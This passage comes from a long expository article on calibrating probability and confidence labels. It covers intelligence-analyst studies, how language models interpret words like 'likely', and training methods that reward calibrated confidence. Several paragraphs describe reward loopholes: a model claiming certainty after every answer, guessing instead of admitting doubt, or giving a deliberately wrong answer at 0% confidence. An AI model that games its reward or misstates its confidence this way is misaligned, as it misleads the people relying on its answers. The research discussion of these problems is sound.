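$$0.016 - 0.182 + 0.240 = 0.074$$

where 0.016 is the calibration error (reliability), 0.182 is resolution, and 0.240 is uncertainty. Resolution was 76% of its maximum possible value. In Philip Tetlock's well-known study of political experts, the equivalent figure for the best forecasters was about 20%, though they were answering different questions.

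Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events that analysts rated at 75% happened more often than that, and events they rated at 25% happened less often. Analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. The effect of difficulty is surprising, because people are usually overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgments to skeptical managers and officials.

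A consistent error of this kind is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes every forecast $f$ away from 50%:

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

Here $t$ is the corrected forecast and $a$ controls the size of the push, with 1 meaning no change. The best value of $a$ was 2.2, which turns 60% into 71% and 75% into 92%. The typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, and the Brier score would improve only to about 0.060. The researchers chose $a$ using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. This overstates the improvement, though probably not by much, because there was only one adjustable number and there were 1,514 forecasts.

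The secretariat's scale has no value for 71%, so they also tried moving each corrected forecast to the nearest value on it. A 6 became 7.5, a 7.5 became 9, and a 9 became 10. The typical gap was then 4.6 points, which was almost as good. But this version turns every "almost certain" into a certainty, which would mislead a minister if even a few of those forecasts fail. Correcting the forecasts also risks adjusting them twice, because experienced readers may already have learned to treat the division's forecasts as too cautious.

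These results leave out about a third of the unconditional forecasts, and the missing ones were vaguer than the rest. In 372, analysts used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise for a number. Another 381 had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecasts themselves were ambiguous. When Mandel and Barnes treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097. When they gave the ambiguous outcomes intermediate values, it rose to 0.090. Both scores are still far better than 0.240.

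The check on ambiguous outcomes was lenient, however. It counted an unknown outcome as 0.5, so the forecast's squared error could not exceed 0.25, while a 90% forecast that turns out wrong has a squared error of 0.81. The study also didn't score conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely") or explanations of past and current events, which together made up 40% of the judgments.

It is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. The analysts chose what to forecast, and one published forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. The researchers didn't compare the analysts with outsiders answering the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change". An AUROC of 0.913 on the harder forecasts is reassuring, but "harder" means only harder than the division's other forecasts.

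The study covers one division with 15 analysts, and seven senior analysts made 68% of the forecasts. They were specialists in their regions, and a manager reviewed each forecast, often along with colleagues. Another agency might have less experienced staff, weaker review or the opposite bias. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations to study their own results before making their forecasts more extreme.

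The results show that people who use a fixed scale can produce highly informative labels, but they don't establish that the scale or the scoring made the analysts accurate. The study had no comparison group of analysts who didn't use numbers, and the analysts apparently received no systematic feedback on their accuracy during those years. Without the scoring, though, nobody would have known that the division was too cautious, or by how much.

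### High, moderate and low confidence

Readers can't tell from a probability alone what it is based on. Two analysts may both give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, one because a rigorous study shows an even race and the other because she knows nothing about the race. US agencies therefore add a confidence level of high, moderate or low.

The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates for the US agencies, introduced standard definitions of these levels in 2005 (reproduced in Marchio). High confidence generally means the information is of high quality or the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or there are serious concerns about the sources. ICD 203 forbids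 analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

A confidence level is thus meant mainly as a basis label, but readers can easily mistake it for a probability. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programs. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out two possible readings. The analysts might have thought the claim was 90% likely to be true, or they might have put it at about 60% and used "high confidence" to mean that most of them agreed it was probably right. The difference could have mattered a great deal in the debate about invading Iraq, but it got little discussion at the time.

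Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three things that "confidence" can mean. They start from the idea that an analyst can be uncertain about what the right probability is. If $g(q)$ is the weight she gives to each possible value $q$, the single probability she reports is the average:

$$p = \int_0^1 q\,g(q)\,dq$$

Two analysts can report the same $p$ with very different distributions $g$. The three meanings of confidence describe where $g$ came from, how wide it is, and how it might change.

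- *Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which the judgment rests on evidence about the case rather than on prior beliefs. One could measure it by comparing $g$ with what it would have been if the analyst had started with no leanings.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely plausible estimates differ. When President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%.
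- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further work in the time available. In fall 2010, Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By spring 2011, the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, so there was less reason to wait.

In standard decision theory, only the average $p$ matters if a decision maker must choose now. The other properties matter when the decision maker can wait or has to justify the decision to others.

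Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and travel restrictions after a reported terrorist plot. Each included a probability, which varied by 15 percentage points, and a statement about each kind of confidence. In the rescue scenario, for example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%. The analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, disagreed slightly or significantly, and did or didn't expect their estimate to change substantially with more investigation.

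The participants rated how much they supported acting, how much they wanted to gather more information, and how hard the action would be to justify ethically and politically. The probability and all three kinds of confidence each affected at least two of these four ratings. The effects on support for acting were all statistically significant except that of reliable evidence, which fell just short ($p = 0.06$).

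The answers about waiting show how the labels can interact. On a seven-point scale, average support for gathering more information was:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

If more work could change the estimate, the officials wanted to wait, and disagreement among the analysts made little difference. They were much more willing to act when the analysts agreed and more work was unlikely to help. A single "moderate confidence" label would have hidden this distinction.

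In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made forecasts about politics and rated each of the three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election, for example, people tended to think that they had good evidence and that their estimate was unlikely to change, but that reasonable people could disagree. The experiment measured whether people could tell the three kinds of confidence apart, but didn't test whether forecasts with higher ratings came true more often.

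The agencies haven't shown this for their own confidence levels either, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released under freedom-of-information rules. The paper, which uses information up to April 2019, explains that ICD 203 required confidence levels from 2007 without defining them, and that agencies then chose different criteria. All of them emphasized source quality most, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what the levels meant. A 2013 instruction to state likelihood and confidence separately, which later became part of the directive, didn't end the confusion.

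The paper notes that most reports appear to default to "moderate" confidence, and concludes that repeated revisions of the guidance have failed to show that the levels accurately convey how uncertain judgments are. It is an internal argument for reform, not a statistical study, and doesn't report how many judgments carried each level. But if most are "moderate", the label can do little to help readers tell strong judgments from weak ones, however well an agency defines it.

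The paper's options are to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. One reason it gives for revisiting the problem is that AI might be used to calculate and convey uncertainty.

One of its examples shows how unsettled the concept is. The paper calls it nonsensical to write that one country "almost certainly" will invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a similar real case. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons program, but that he could offer this judgment only with low confidence because the agency couldn't find the other facilities such a program would need. Bush, whose policy required an imminent threat before a preemptive attack, decided not to strike.

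Whether the paper or Hayden is right depends on what "confidence" means. If it means the range of reasonable opinion, the paper is right, because a probability of 95% to 99% leaves little room for different estimates. If it means the reliability of the evidence, Hayden's statement makes sense, since an analyst can be nearly certain from background knowledge alone. A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell which the writer meant.

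### Rating the source and the information separately

Military intelligence has an older practice of labeling the source and the information separately. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. A letter rates the source, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), with F if nobody can judge. A number rates the information, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 if nobody can judge. A "probably true" report from a "usually reliable" source is rated B2.

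In its manual, the US Army told raters to judge the source's reliability and the information's accuracy independently, so a good source with an implausible story might get A5. Such mismatched ratings seem to have been rare. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, cites an earlier field exercise in which matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings. B2 alone made up 74%, so readers of those reports would have learned very little from the code.

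Samet studied how 37 Army captains finishing an intelligence course interpreted the ratings. In one task, they saw one of the two ratings and estimated the probability of each possible value of the other. Ten captains treated the two as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, for example by assuming that a C source would most likely come with a 3.

The captains also estimated how likely a report was to be true under each combination of ratings. Their average estimates were 96% for A1, 75% for E1, 38% for A5 and 14% for E5. The rating of the information affected these estimates much more than the rating of the source. Lowering the information rating by one level had about the same effect as lowering the source rating by two.

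The captains' estimates also suggest that they saw the two ratings as overlapping. They gave a report from a "usually reliable" source a 73% chance of being true when they knew nothing else, and a "probably true" report 79%. Starting from even odds, two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would combine to about 91%, but the captains gave a report with both ratings (B2) only 81%. This may well have been sensible, because a source's past record is a good reason to believe its next report, and raters are likely to have used it already in judging the information. In that case, the second rating adds little to the first.

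Individual captains also assigned very different probabilities to the same words, ranging from 40% to 80% for "possibly true". When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly rate the source and the information independently.

Samet proposed replacing both ratings with a single number, the probability that the report is true given all available information, including how often the source has been right. Of the 37 captains, 21 favored a single scale. A single number would be much easier to score against outcomes, but it would hide the difference between a well-sourced 60% and a guess of 60%. The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment took that difference into account when judging how hard an action would be to defend in public.

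## Whether confidence words keep the same meaning

Chatbot answers contain words such as "likely" far more often than percentages, and no directive defines what a model means by them. A reader could learn from experience how much to trust a model's "likely", but only if the word indicates about the same reliability across tasks. Researchers have asked models what number each word means and, separately, counted how often a model's answers are right when it uses the word. A model could pass one test and fail the other, just as a person may know that "almost certain" means about 95% and still say it about claims that are wrong a third of the time.

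### What number models give for a word

Mosteller and Youtz (1990) provide the usual human benchmark in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, which collects average interpretations of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. Most averages differed only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

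They also found that "very" and negation each roughly halve the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points short of certainty, so "very likely" is 15 points short, at 85%. "Unlikely" then means 15%, and "very unlikely" means about 7.5%.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to match each of 11 expressions to a number from 0 to 100. Each model gave ten answers per expression. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers than the human benchmark. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. Human averages for "possible" also vary. Duan, Liu and colleagues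 (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, put it at 46% after combining 2,663 ratings from several studies.

Models also treat opposites more symmetrically than people do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were equally strong, their probabilities would add up to 100%. The halving rule predicts a total of about 85%, and the human benchmark matches it, which means people treat "unlikely" as the stronger word. The models' total is almost 96%, so they treat the two words as closer to equal in strength.

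Petridis and colleagues warn that someone who reads "side effects are unlikely" may therefore think the risk is lower than the model's estimate. They report some evidence, which they call suggestive, that the upward shift is about two percentage points larger for negative words. They assume that when a model writes "unlikely", it has in effect assigned the probability it would give if asked to define the word, but their experiment doesn't test this.

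Asking for a short explanation made most models' answers more consistent across tries, but it also increased the differences between models, and some small models stopped doing the task correctly. GPT-5.4 nano rated "impossible" near 0 on some tries, at 50 on others and at 90 on at least one. The open model gpt-oss-20b once rated "almost certain" at 1 because it was estimating how likely the prompt's wording was to appear in ordinary text.

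The researchers then tested whether models convert numbers to words and back consistently. They gave a model a random number, such as 43, and asked for a word or phrase that fits it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for the number. The error is the distance between the two numbers.

Always answering "even chance" would give an average error of 25 points. Some error is also unavoidable if a model only ever uses $k$ different numbers. At best, these are evenly spaced and each covers a stretch of $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width:

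$$\text{lowest possible error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

| Model | Different numbers used | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The best models are consistent enough for most purposes. Four small models, including Llama 3 8B, did no better than always answering "even chance", which would give an average error of 25 points. Their errors were between 26 and 28 points, which isn't clearly worse with only 30 random numbers per model. Gemma4 8B typically chose about three different phrases in five tries at the same number, so its wording would vary even if its confidence stayed the same.

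Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether models understand these words as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Seven of the models agreed with the people as a group more closely than the average participant did.

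Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 differed significantly from a human survey on 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, though its median for "almost certain" was the same. Because people disagree so much with each other, a model can differ measurably from the group and still be closer to it than most individuals are.

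The language of the prompt can matter too. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese prompts, the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. Translation may partly explain the shift, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

Belem and colleagues also found that models' own knowledge affected how they interpreted another speaker's words. For statements about well-known facts, such as the capital of Peru, the six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7 points lower on average for false statements than true ones. For the word "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

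A model can change a confidence label when it passes on a claim. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". When the claim was that humans cause climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" this. When the claim was that vaccines are linked to autism, its headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. The second headline is less misleading about vaccines than a faithful one would have been, but it understates how confident the scientists in the passage were.

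### How often answers with a given word are right

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, ignore what the words mean to people and look only at the model's record. They define *marker confidence* as the share of answers containing a certain word or phrase that are right. Despite the name, it measures accuracy. For a marker $W$, a dataset $D$ and a model $M$,

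$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{\text{right answers containing } W}{\text{all answers containing } W}$$

Suppose the engineer with the failed export keeps score of the model's answers on two subjects:

| Marker | Server questions | Network questions |
|---|---|---|
| "fairly certain" | 36 of 40 right (90%) | 12 of 20 right (60%) |
| "probably" | 21 of 30 right (70%) | 26 of 40 right (65%) |

After the server questions, the engineer might reasonably decide that "fairly certain" means 90% and "probably" means 70%. On network questions, these values are off by 30 points for 20 answers and by 5 points for 40, or 13.3 points on average. The labels' order of reliability has also reversed, so the engineer would double-check the more reliable answers first.

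Liu and colleagues did this with seven models and seven datasets, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They told the models to include one marker in each answer. They measured how often answers with each marker were correct on one set of questions, then used those rates as the confidence levels for new questions from the same dataset or another. For comparison, they asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

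| Model | Markers, same dataset | Markers, other datasets | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

A marker's record on one kind of question is a fair guide to its reliability on similar questions, but the average error more than doubles on different kinds of questions. For GPT-4o, the model's stated numerical confidence was a better guide in both cases.

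Some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose a model writes "likely" in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. The word then triples the odds that an answer is right. If the model gets 80% of the questions in one subject right and 20% in another, its "likely" answers are right 92% of the time in the first and 43% in the second. No single percentage describes what "likely" means, even though the model uses it the same way in both subjects. In the data, each marker's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76.

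Differences in difficulty alone would not change how the markers rank, but the rankings changed a great deal. The correlation between marker rankings on different datasets averaged only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. Some of this is noise, because the analysis included markers with as few as ten uses, for which Liu and colleagues put the margin of error at about 23 points. But when they kept only markers with at least 100 uses, the average correlation was still 0.21. Even within mathematics, the correlation between rankings on an easy and a hard set of problems was only 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another.

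### Whether the words track internal confidence

A confidence marker could consistently reflect the model's own certainty even if the accuracy of the sentences containing it varies. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this with 13 models and 11 datasets. It measures internal confidence rather than accuracy, by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradict the sentence. A marker's value is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it.

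The levels again shifted between tasks. A marker's value from one dataset was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from that dataset, and by 12 to 29 points on other datasets, depending on the model. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points on the same dataset to 26 points on others.

The order of the markers looked much more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models, but much of this stability came from counting the absence of any hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. In most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging is more consistent across tasks than the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

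The markers' values were also bunched together, which can make a model look more stable than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across datasets, at 12 points, but within a dataset its markers typically differed from their average by only about 8%. If all of a model's words accompany nearly the same confidence, confusing one with another causes little error, but the reader also learns little from them. Telling models in the prompt that they had good access to their own uncertainty narrowed the spread further in all four models tested.

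### When "very likely" scores 36%

On science exam questions, Duan and colleagues give GPT-4o's "very likely" a score of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for human readers. To get the model scores, they told models to include uncertainty expressions from a long list in their answers, then fitted a score to each expression so that an answer's average score best predicted whether it was right. Because the fitting uses only correctness, these scores measure accuracy, although the paper describes them as reflecting the model's internal uncertainty.

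The figure for "very likely" is weak evidence. The fitting used 300 questions per dataset, and the tables don't show how many answers each score is based on. Seven other phrases, including "because" and "closely tied", have exactly the same score of 0.355, which would be unlikely if each score were based on many answers, so these phrases were probably rare. Other scores are even less plausible. "Likely" scores 0.000 for GPT-4o on the science questions, while for GPT-3.5 on the medical questions it scores 0.997 and "highly likely" scores 0.008.

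Some of the counted phrases may also not express confidence. The analysis counted "most likely" in one of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers as a sign of confidence, but the question had asked for the "most likely underlying cause", so the model may only have been repeating the question's wording.

The results for whole answers are more convincing. When GPT-4o's expressions were read with their human meanings, their AUROC on grade-school math problems was 0.41, worse than guessing. Fitted scores raised it to about 0.6. Scores fitted to one model's answers had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on other models' answers to the science questions. Like the phrases that Tian and colleagues tested, these words contain information that readers can miss if they take them at face value, and some of that information is common to different models.

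### Fixed glossaries and numbers

One remedy is to give each word an official range, as US intelligence agencies do, and tell models to follow it and print the range next to the word. Readers rarely look up a range themselves. In an earlier experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, participants with a link to the definitions used by the UN's climate panel opened it only about one time in eight. Without the range, readers tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

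The best models would lose little precision by using a glossary of confidence words. Replacing each probability with the middle of its band on the seven-band US scale gives an average error of about 4.7 percentage points, assuming probabilities are spread evenly over the scale. GPT-5.5 has an error of 4.5 points when it chooses its own words.

Even if a glossary defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance, someone has to check that 55% to 80% of a model's "likely" claims are true. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest doing this separately for each subject and again when the model changes. Training might make the words' meanings more stable, but that would need the same check.

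Asking models for numbers avoids the need for a glossary and makes scoring easier, but it doesn't ensure accuracy. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on people, calls numbers precise and unambiguous but notes that people's intuitive estimates are overconfident. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models' stated numbers were off by 16.6 points on average, almost as much as confidence words interpreted by their accuracy on another dataset. For most of those models, readers would have done better with a table showing how often answers with each word had been correct on similar questions.

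Numbers can make a hunch seem too precise, as some intelligence analysts feared, and they also leave out some of what words convey. People tend to take "I am almost certain" as a statement about the speaker's knowledge, but "it is almost certain" as one about chance in the world, according to research that Belem and colleagues cite. A model might give 70% both to the claim that the disk started to fill on Tuesday and to the claim that it will fill up again by Friday. The engineer can settle the first claim now by reading the logs, but can't settle the second until Friday.

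## Whether training makes labels more accurate

People can correct a model's labels after it writes them, using a record of how often the claims it labels "likely" prove right. Developers can also try to train the model to write more accurate labels. Training makes some outputs more common by rewarding them, so the result depends on which outputs developers reward.

### What correctness rewards do to labels

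*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Most benchmarks grade models this way. A student who is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank. Similarly, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three tries.

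Some factual errors are hard to avoid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The model could still label those answers doubtful, but a reward based only on correctness doesn't train it to. A model that writes "certain" after every answer gets the same reward as one that gives the same answers but writes "doubtful" after the wrong ones.

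### Why a squared penalty favors honest numbers

To make labels informative, the reward has to depend on them. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, as in the Brier score. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last term by choosing a different $q$, and the term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. The square matters, as the case of $p = 0.7$ shows:

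| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected penalty without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without the square, the model would do best by claiming certainty about an answer that is wrong three times in ten.

The penalty encourages a model to state $p$ but doesn't give it a way to determine $p$. A model that can't tell its easy questions from its hard ones will get the lowest average penalty by stating its overall accuracy every time.

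### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared penalty to the numbers a model might write. After its answer, the model writes a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before that, it has some probability $w_i$ of writing each number $i$. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

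If the answer is wrong and the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "40", the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.68. Training reduces the loss by making "40" more likely and "90" less likely. The expected loss is provably lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only a right or wrong mark for each answer, so nobody has to know that chance in advance.

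They trained three open models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on four other question sets, covering trivia, grade-school math, multi-step yes-or-no questions and common misconceptions. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC before and after training, with plain averages over the four other sets.

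| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

On average across all five sets, ConfTuner beat two earlier training methods, which needed 100,000 and 9 million sampled responses, and it also beat averaging the confidence from three separate prompts. But Qwen's confidence was still off by 42 percentage points on the kind of question it had trained on. Training may stop far short of the best possible outcome identified in the proof.

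Training the Llama model to give numerical confidence also improved its verbal labels. When the researchers asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, AUROC averaged 0.65, against 0.57 before training. They also trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had a lower ECE than GPT-4o's own (0.097 against 0.164), but their AUROC was only slightly higher (0.628 against 0.595), and about three quarters of that gain came from one set of questions.

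### Rewarding the answer and the number together

ConfTuner adjusts the confidence a model states after its answer. Reinforcement learning affects the answers too, because the model generates whole responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the only reward is for calibration, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

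Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The logarithmic penalty, another common scoring rule, also favors stating the true chance, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than the model's best one. If the best answer has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward under that rule is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

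The researchers call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, they had removed both paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some answers would warrant doubt. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and with ordinary reinforcement learning plus a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer was correct. They also tested all three methods on six other sets of questions.

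| Method | HotpotQA: share right / ECE / AUROC | Other sets: share right / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 54% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a second model | 63% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 54% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

Training with RLCR made a model's confidence on HotpotQA close to perfectly calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model was better calibrated than the alternatives, but its confidence was still off by 21 points on average. It could also assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

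Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number. Without the new reward, the analysis helped little, reducing the ordinary model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Results were weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 math problems instead. ECE was 0.10 on math and 0.25 on other subjects, and AUROC was 0.67 on math and 0.60 on other subjects. When they first showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, AUROC rose to 0.78 on math and 0.66 on other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

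### How ordinary reinforcement learning affects calibration

The ordinary model's results on HotpotQA look like those of a model that claims certainty every time. It was wrong 37% of the time, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. On the other question sets, the error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.46. This is what one would expect if labels don't affect the reward, although the incentive alone would also allow any other constant confidence level.

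Its ECE on HotpotQA still improved, because accuracy rose by 23 points. Where accuracy didn't rise, ECE got worse. Wang and colleagues, whose study of reasoning models found that they rarely state low confidence, report the same pattern for Qwen3-8B:

| Study and training data | ECE on the training subject | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
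| Damani and colleagues, math | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues, math | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a version of ECE that counts only groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, so that rising accuracy doesn't mislead them. On problems from a 2024 math competition, ordinary reinforcement learning raised this error from 0.312 to 0.362 for Qwen3-8B, and average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their explanation is that a reward for correctness is highest when the model puts all its probability on one rewarded response, and that the model becomes just as decisive on similar questions where that response is wrong.

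Reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement learning method to two models and tested them on trivia and common-sense questions. For Llama 3 8B, ECE rose from 0.265 to 0.309 and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.506. But for Mistral 7B, ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.182, with almost no change in accuracy or AUROC. The effect seems to depend on the model and the details of the training.

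Ma and colleagues also argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its most confident responses are right more often than the rest. Training can lower its average confidence by making those responses less frequent, which also makes the model less accurate. This is consistent with the result of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best final outcome, because the conflict arises during training.

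To remedy this, they apply the correctness reward only to the words of the answer and the calibration reward only to the words that state confidence. They also compare stated confidence with the share of right answers across a group of attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than marking a single attempt right or wrong. This reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE on five math benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched ordinary reinforcement learning and was 4.3% higher than with RLCR. Wang and colleagues tested the same methods on more benchmarks and didn't find this accuracy advantage. Their math accuracy averaged 64.7% with separate rewards, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the conflict may matter little in practice.

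*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) takes a more drastic approach, replacing the model's written confidence number with the relative probability of two reserved special tokens. Training can adjust this probability directly, without the noise from sampling a written number. A reader would see the confidence value only if other software displayed it.

### Models that never practice low confidence

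Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model almost never writes "30%", it gets almost no chance to learn when "30%" is right. Wang and colleagues work out how strongly training pushes a model toward each confidence value:

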